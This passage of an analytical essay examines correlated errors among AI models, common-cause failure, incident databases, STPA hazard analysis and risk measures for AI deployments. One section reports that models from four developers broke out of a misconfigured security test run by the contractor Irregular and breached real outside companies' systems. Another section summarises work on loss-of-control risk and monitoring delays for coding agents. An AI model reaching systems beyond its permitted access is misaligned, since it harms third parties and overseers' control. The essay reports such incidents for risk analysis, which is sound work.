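If the two models are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to treat different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They applied it to 130 models and compared each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity still rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

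Tests from 2026 also suggest that choosing models from different companies gives little protection. The table shows the correlation between two models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Test | Same company | Different companies |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two answers is better | 0.40 (Google's Gemini models) | 0.42 |
| Mixed questions, mostly easy | 0.53 | 0.46 |
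| Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The first row comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), and the other two come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026). *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.59 between different small models when they estimate unknown quantities. The correlation was not clearly different for models of the same family.

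A standard formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent models. If *n* models have an average correlation of *r*, their combined answer is about as reliable as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The six leading models in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of 0.44, so they are equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent models. If each had a sixth of the market, the effective number of models would be 6.

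When a leading model was paired with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the correlation was only 0.07. Such a pair is also equivalent to about 1.9 independent models. But the open-weight models were less accurate on this test, so replacing five of the leading models with one open-weight model wouldn't necessarily give better judgments.

Models' errors can be correlated even when the models don't share a flaw. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measured each error as the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. If three forecasters all reasonably give an event a 60% chance and it doesn't happen, all three have an error of 0.6.

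### Does voting help?

Companies sometimes ask several models the same question and accept the majority's answer. This works badly when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

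Voting did better in a test of programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Using different models therefore helped, but using different prompts made almost no difference.

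They built on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programs that people had written independently often failed on the same inputs. Replacing a shared model with separate human teams therefore wouldn't remove all shared failures.

Unusual inputs matter especially for accidents. Nogueira and colleagues scored shared failures on a scale where 0 means independence, and the average rose from 2.04 on ordinary inputs to 3.39 on extreme ones. Part of this increase comes from the scale, because scores depend on the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3 on ten tests and about 4.4 on 20, and each problem had about twice as many extreme tests as ordinary ones.

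Their stronger models also had failures that were less like those of other models, the reverse of what the multiple-choice studies found. This may be because programs can go wrong in many more ways than answers to a question with four options. A company should therefore test models on its own kind of work before assuming that better models will share more or fewer mistakes.

### When all the models fail

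Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose a company receives four equally common types of request. Model A fails on types 1 and 2, model B on types 1 and 3, and model C on types 1 and 4. Each model fails on half the requests, and each pair fails together on a quarter, as if the models were independent. But all three fail together on type 1, which is also a quarter of requests. If C fails on types 2 and 3 instead, each pair still fails together on a quarter of requests, but all three never fail on the same request.

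Chen measured joint failures directly in 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%.

The form of the question made a large difference to how often every model failed. For each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models answered correctly. When Chen removed the options from 79 questions of this kind, every model was wrong on 10 of them (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Most deployments don't offer a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often models fail together.

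Reliability engineers use common-cause models for this problem. In the version that Chen uses, a shared cause makes all the systems fail with probability *s*. Otherwise, each fails independently with probability *q*. For *m* systems:

*chance that all fail = s + (1 − s) × q<sup>m</sup>*

Suppose each of three systems fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures come from the shared cause. Then *s* is 0.1%, *q* is about 0.9%, and the chance that all three fail is about 0.1%. If the systems failed independently, that chance would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million, so the shared cause makes joint failure about a thousand times as likely.

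| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two systems fail | All three of three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If the systems share a tenth of their failures, adding a third system hardly reduces the risk. Halving the shared failures would cut the risk roughly in half, so a company would do better to look for what its systems have in common than to add another one.

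A tenth may be too low for AI models. The best model in Chen's maths test missed 16.4% of the problems, and the other 66 models also missed nearly a third of these. Some of the shared failures may come from the test itself, since one error in the answer key would count against all 67 models. But models in a deployment can also fail together if they rely on one faulty database.

### One contractor, four companies

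The shared cause can lie entirely outside the models. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests the cybersecurity abilities of AI models, set up its tests incorrectly and gave models access to the internet. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that a Meta model then entered an outside company's online service. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI also reached real organisations during Irregular's tests.

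If an analyst gave the four developers equal shares, the effective number would be 4 when counted by developer but 1 when counted by testing contractor, because all four use Irregular. A dependency graph of a customer's deployment would probably omit Irregular, because it plays no part in the model's daily operation.

Outsiders took time to learn that the cases were connected. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four companies in late July that their models had breached outside systems, and that Irregular considers all the breaches one issue. But the companies announced them separately, with Google last. Someone who counted the announcements as independent failures would have badly underestimated the chance of another. A database of AI incidents should therefore record the suppliers and contractors involved as well as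 the model.

The breaches also happened at different times. Gemini's took place in May, about two months before Irregular told the companies, and any test in the same environment during that time carried the same risk. Unlike with a model update that a provider pushes to everyone, anyone who noticed this fault would have had time to protect later tests.

### Is sharing always worse?

Sharing a model can do harm even when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each want to hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. They can use their own human evaluators or share an algorithm that is more accurate than either.

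Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each of two hiring firms does better using a shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would have done better if both had used people. When they share the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas a separate evaluator would have given it an independent opinion. The firm that chooses first is also more likely to take the best candidate. The proof applies to a simplified market and includes no data on how often this happens. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that the overall risk there doesn't seem grave.

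Simulations by Kim, Garg and colleagues, using real CVs and job descriptions, also gave mixed results. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen AI model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Only 0.3% would have got none if the firms had picked applicants at random, though some of the applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. When each firm had one post to fill, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms shared one model. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from different companies, because the models' accuracy made up for their shared errors.

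None of these harms is a system accident. If more concentrated markets turned out to reject more good applicants, that would be concerning, but it wouldn't support Perrow's theory. Even a wrong drug dose that one model recommends at 300 hospitals could be a simple component failure repeated 300 times. It would be closer to a system accident if the program meant to catch the mistake ran on the same model and missed it for the same reason.

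### Choosing a second model

A company may want a second model to take over during an outage or to check the first model's work. The best model for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other. Suppose the refund company's main model makes mistakes on 100 of 5,000 test requests, and the company tries two other models on the same requests.

| | Mistakes on all 5,000 requests | Mistakes on the 100 that the main model got wrong |
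|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 (1.8%) | 60 |
| Model B | 200 (4%) | 15 |

Model A is the better replacement because it makes fewer than half as many mistakes as model B, but model B is the better checker. If a clerk reviews every request on which the checker and the main model disagree, at most 15 of the main model's 100 mistakes would go unreviewed with model B, compared with up to 60 with model A. The clerk would have more requests to review with model B, because it would also disagree with the main model on at least 185 requests that the main model got right.

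The company should have the second model answer each request before it sees the first model's answer. When Goel and colleagues had AI models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy.

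## Can the measures rank AI deployments by risk?

Propagation cost, the response ratio, exposure before detection and the effective number of models can rank some pairs of deployments. But most rankings depend on how much weight each measure gets, and nobody has the data to choose those weights. None of the four measures covers the hazard, which can also change the ranking. The measures are more useful for deciding which deployments safety engineers should examine first.

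### Three deployments

Suppose an analyst has measured three deployments:

| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation cost | 75% | 30% | 20% |
| Response ratio | 8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Exposure before detection | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Effective number of models | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

A lower value is better for every measure except the effective number of models. A is worse than B on three measures and equal on the fourth, so the analyst can rank A as riskier without deciding which measures matter most. The analyst can't do this for any other pair. Faults in C spread less widely inside the deployment than faults in A or B, and staff have more time to stop them. But C's supplier sends updates to everyone before anyone notices a fault, and most of C's market relies on one model.

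Most pairs will have this problem. If the four measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two randomly chosen deployments is worse than the other on all four would be one in eight (2 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½). A fifth unrelated measure would reduce the chance to one in sixteen.

Two hospitals that use the same supplier for the same job would also have the same exposure and effective number of models, so those measures couldn't help anyone choose between them.

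### Choosing the weights

To combine the measures, the analyst has to put them on a common scale, such as 0 to 1, where 1 is worst. Propagation cost and exposure are already shares. A response ratio *R* can become *R*/(1 + *R*), which turns 8 into 0.89, 0.5 into 0.33 and 0.2 into 0.17. An effective number *N* can become 1/*N*, which turns 3.3 into 0.30 and 1.2 into 0.83.

The table shows the weighted averages for two sets of weights. The internal weights emphasise what happens inside a deployment, and the supplier weights emphasise what it shares with other deployments.

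| | Internal weights | Supplier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation cost | 40% | 10% |
| Response ratio | 40% | 10% |
| Exposure before detection | 10% | 40% |
| Effective number of models | 10% | 40% |
| **Score for A** | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| **Score for B** | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| **Score for C** | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Deployment A ranks as the riskiest under the internal weights, and deployment C ranks as the riskiest under the supplier weights. Both sets are reasonable. A company that can redesign its own system might prefer the internal weights, while a regulator who worries about hundreds of companies failing together might prefer the supplier weights.

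The choice of scale can also change the ranking. With weights of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, B scores 0.31 and C scores 0.26. If the analyst keeps these weights but instead divides each response ratio by the largest one, 8, B scores 0.18 and C scores 0.19.

Adding up scores is also a questionable way to apply Perrow's theory. An extremely complex but loosely coupled deployment would get a middling total, though Perrow expected system accidents only where complexity and tight coupling were both high. Multiplying the scores might be closer to what he meant, but he gave no formula.

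Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) have a similar problem in *The Missing Variable*. They propose multiplying the usual estimate of risk by a number from just above 0 to 2, which represents how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation work together. They reason, sensibly, that the usual calculation tends to credit any new monitor with reducing risk and overlooks how operators will react to it. But they don't specify how to combine the technical, human and organisational parts of their number, and they compare two designs of a hydrogen refuelling system only qualitatively.

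### Adding the hazard

Suppose A writes property adverts, and its worst plausible mistake would cost $10,000. B recommends drug doses, and the hospital puts the worst harm at $10 million. C pays refunds and could lose $1 million. If we assume, generously, that the scores with internal weights are proportional to the chance of an accident, we can compare the risks by multiplying each score by the harm. This gives about 7,900 for A, 2.9 million for B and 330,000 for C.

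With hazard included, B is the riskiest and A the least risky. This reverses the order of A and B, the only pair that could be ranked without weights. B would rank above A whenever B's worst harm was more than about 2.7 times as large as A's.

The same equipment can also be much more dangerous in one place than another. Leveson's *Safety-III* compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall, where the gun is just as reliable. Similarly, two companies could run identical agents with identical scores, one to sort holiday photos and the other to sort X-rays.

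If we compare only deployments with similar hazards, we don't have to put a monetary value on a patient's life or treat a score as if it were a probability.

### What a test would need

Researchers could choose weights less arbitrarily if they knew which deployments had more accidents. They would score many deployments with similar hazards, wait, and count serious incidents without looking at the scores. If *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are the yearly incident rates in the low-scoring and high-scoring groups, each group needs about:

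*deployment-years = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (1/r<sub>1</sub> + 1/r<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (ln(r<sub>2</sub>/r<sub>1</sub>))<sup>2</sup>*

A deployment-year is one deployment in use for one year. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose low-scoring deployments have one serious incident per 1,000 deployment-years and high-scoring ones have two. The formula gives 7.84 × 1,500 / 0.48, or about 24,500 deployment-years in each group. Researchers would expect about 25 incidents in the low-scoring group and 49 in the high-scoring group. With 5,000 deployments in each group, they would have to wait nearly five years, and most companies would have replaced their models several times by then.

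Other assumptions would require more data. If the high-scoring group had only 1.5 times as many incidents, each group would need about 80,000 deployment-years. If only a tenth of serious incidents were system accidents, a test of Perrow's theory would need about 245,000. The formula also assumes that incidents happen independently. If a bad update typically caused ten incidents at once, researchers would need roughly ten times as much data.

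Unreported incidents add to the uncertainty. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating how far they could change a result. Suppose companies report 10 incidents in the low-scoring group and 20 in the high-scoring group, but up to half of the incidents in each group go unreported. The low-scoring group could then have had 10 to 20 incidents and the high-scoring group 20 to 40, so the high-scoring group could have had anywhere from the same number to four times as many.

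Even a genuine doubling might have another cause. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also gives a formula for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a rate ratio *RR* completely:

*required strength = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))*

A confounder such as heavy use could explain all of a doubled incident rate among high-scoring deployments if it made both a high score and an incident at least 2 + √2 (about 3.4) times as likely. That is quite possible, just as plant size could explain Wolf's results for refineries.

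### What the incident databases contain

The test needs about 74 incidents, and public databases contain more than that. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents and similar systems. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. These cases involve too many different hazards for a single comparison, but the larger problem is that nobody knows how many similar deployments had no incident.

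Without that number, the records can be very misleading. In cases where a generative AI system acted, 54% of records for fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% for systems that needed human approval. This difference doesn't establish that approval prevents harm, because many records come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness without hurting anyone. Only two of the records for systems that needed approval came from real attacks or spontaneous failures, compared with 33 for fully autonomous systems. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

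The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports. TIME reports that its annual incident count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, partly because the media covered AI more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how often people report harm, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. A single entry can also cover many cases. They searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

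*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the database against a better source, the reports California requires from companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads. These companies must report collisions within ten days and their total mileage every year. The database recorded at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the monthly numbers was only 0.12. Some of this mismatch may arise because the database also includes incidents outside California and incidents in cars with human supervision.

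California's mileage figures show why the amount of use matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance (p = .27), but checking for one at all requires mileage data. Abraham and colleagues had no such figures for deepfakes, so they estimated use from the number of people who had starred eight tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

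The OECD's monitor has the same gap. It finds incidents through a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page says that incidents reported in the media and academic publications are probably only a small subset of all incidents. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) compares themes by their share of coverage, so a theme's share can fall just because journalists have become more interested in another theme.

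Databases may also leave out the information researchers need to identify a system accident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, recorded only one main failure for each. This is a reasonable way to summarise so many cases, but a system accident by definition involves several failures, so recording only one makes it look like a component failure.

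Mandatory reports are a more promising source of incident data, but they don't solve the problem either. Mengesha and colleagues describe the rules as of May 2026. The EU AI Act provides for reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk. These reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, such as catastrophic harm and loss of control. Most deployments fall outside all of these rules, and most figures on how widely companies use AI are not public.

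### Analysing one design at a time

Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms of Perrow came up earlier, would analyse the hazards of each design instead of scoring it. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she defines risk by how well a system's controls keep it within safe limits, not by the probability of failure. Her method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. For the refund company, they might go like this:

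1. The analysts list the losses and hazards. One loss is money paid to the wrong person, and the corresponding hazard is an order for a refund that the company doesn't owe.

2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. Staff supervise the refund agent, the agent instructs the payment tool, and an alert program tells staff about unusual payments.

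3. They look for unsafe control actions. An instruction can be missing, given when it is unsafe, given at the wrong time, or kept up for too long or too short a time. For example, staff might pause refunds after the money has left, or end the pause before anyone has fixed the fault.

4. They work out how each unsafe action could happen. Staff might end the pause early because their screen shows no new alerts, when in fact the alert program has crashed.

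The last step often uncovers a false belief about the state of the system, like the one the misleading valve light caused at Three Mile Island. A dependency graph would show an arrow from the alert program to the staff, but not that silence could mean either safety or a crash.

Leveson uses a 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands to show why this matters. While workers were restarting a reactor, an unexpected reaction produced gas. An automatic device closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas. Pressure rose until the reactor exploded. Earlier tests had shown that the reaction couldn't happen, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests.

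She recommends turning such assumptions into warning signs. At Moerdijk, a change in the catalyst should have prompted a new test. Leaks are a common warning sign in the industry, but she argues that they would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. If she is right, an index that predicts leaks, as Wolf's seemed to, may not predict the worst accidents.

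The best evidence for STPA that Leveson cites comes from a fertiliser plant. Before the plant opened, a team using HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from normal operation, recommended 436 actions but missed a problem with a gas supply valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that didn't know about the fire found the problem with less than half the people and time. This is impressive, but it is only one plant, and Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared the two methods.

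### STPA and AI

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. They worked from documents published by real companies. Using one method, which looks for gaps in a planned control structure, they found a named authority that could expand an agent's use before an audit, but none that could reduce it. Real companies may have such an authority without mentioning it publicly.

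They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay was fast enough, given how quickly agents act. The response ratio makes this comparison, so the two approaches can be combined, using hazard analysis to identify which delay matters and the ratio to check whether it is too long.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA could identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggested that AI models could do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a hazard analysis tool and found that the tool had hazards of its own. For example, it might email a report that contained unresolved errors.

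STPA is hard to use for comparing thousands of deployments. It produces lists of scenarios, and one list may have 40 and another 20 because the first analysts were more thorough, not because the first design is more dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different control structures and find different hazards, though the method makes their reasoning easier to check. Flehmig and colleagues note that even STPA's advocates use it to identify risks, not to calculate their size.

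The time each analysis takes is another obstacle. Suppose a regulator has 5,000 deployments to analyze and ten teams that can each complete 12 analyses a year. The teams would need more than 40 years to finish, and companies would keep changing the deployments in the meantime.

### Choosing where to look first

A measure can help with this problem even if it doesn't rank deployments reliably. Suppose 10% of all deployments have a serious design flaw, but 30% of the highest-scoring ones do. The regulator's teams would expect to find 12 deployments with a flaw if they chose their 120 at random, and 36 if they chose the 120 with the highest scores.

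The regulator should still begin with the hazard. It could identify the deployments that might kill someone, then use the measures to decide which to analyse first. When one deployment is worse than another on every measure, the regulator can analyse it first without any argument about how to weight the measures.

Some of the analyses should cover randomly chosen deployments, because the measures will miss some dangers. This would also test the measures much faster than waiting for accidents would. If the true figures were 30% and 10%, about 60 analyses of high-scoring deployments and 60 of random ones would be enough to detect the difference, which is one year's work for the ten teams. The analysts shouldn't know the scores. The test would show only whether the measures predict the flaws that STPA finds, not whether they predict accidents.

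### Gaming and withheld data

If a good score brought lighter regulation, companies would have a reason to improve the score without improving the system. For example, a company could lower the propagation cost of a five-part chain from 60% to 52.5% by adding 15 programs that only pass messages along. It could also improve its response ratio by warning staff before each drill, or make its market look more diverse by counting one model under two names.

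Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn about this kind of symbolic compliance in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They describe how Boeing told regulators that a flight control system's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The system differed in important ways in the new aircraft, Boeing didn't tell the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company could make the same mistake without intending to deceive anyone if it reused scores from an earlier deployment of the same agent.

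Incident counts also give companies a reason not to look for problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, points out that some figures that companies publish, such as the number of accounts Anthropic bans, partly reflect how much they spend on detection. A company that looked harder for problems would seem more dangerous than one that ignored them. Surprise drills with planted faults would be fairer, because every company would face the same number of faults.

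*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also notes that outsiders can't investigate incidents when developers keep the detailed records to themselves. Financial disclosures fill only part of this gap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison left out private companies that don't file with the regulator, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

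An analyst shouldn't treat missing data as a good result. If C's supplier refused to disclose C's exposure before detection, C's score with the supplier weights could be anything from 0.37 to 0.77. A scores 0.69, so the analyst couldn't tell whether A or C was riskier. A regulator could assume the worst value until the supplier provided the real one, which would give the supplier a reason to disclose it.

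### What regulators use

European law already contains the idea behind some of these measures. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain includes the companies that build products on a model and the customers who use them. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions an event that sets off a ["chain reaction"](#) affecting a whole city, field of activity or community.

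However, the EU AI Act doesn't attach a measure of spread to this definition. It presumes that a model is capable enough to count if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. This threshold measures the computing used in training, not how far or how fast a fault in the model would spread. Two models with the same training could have very different effects if one served a few laboratories and the other ran in thousands of hospitals.

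Annex XIII of the Act comes closer, because its criteria for designating other models include reach, which is presumed high once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This counts the organisations a fault might affect, but not how many of them have a tested backup or how many would receive a bad update before anyone noticed.

The rules on monitoring and reporting don't fill this gap. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to collect and analyse data after release but specifies no method of analysis. According to the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. These deadlines limit how long a company can take to inform the regulator, but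 they don't measure how quickly it can stop the fault.

As of late 2026, no AI regulator seems to have adopted propagation cost, the response ratio, exposure before detection or the effective number of models. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists the proper scope of mandatory reporting as an unsettled question. A regulator could make a modest start by requiring each company to report how many deployments it runs and how heavily customers use them, as California requires companies to report the mileage of their self-driving cars.
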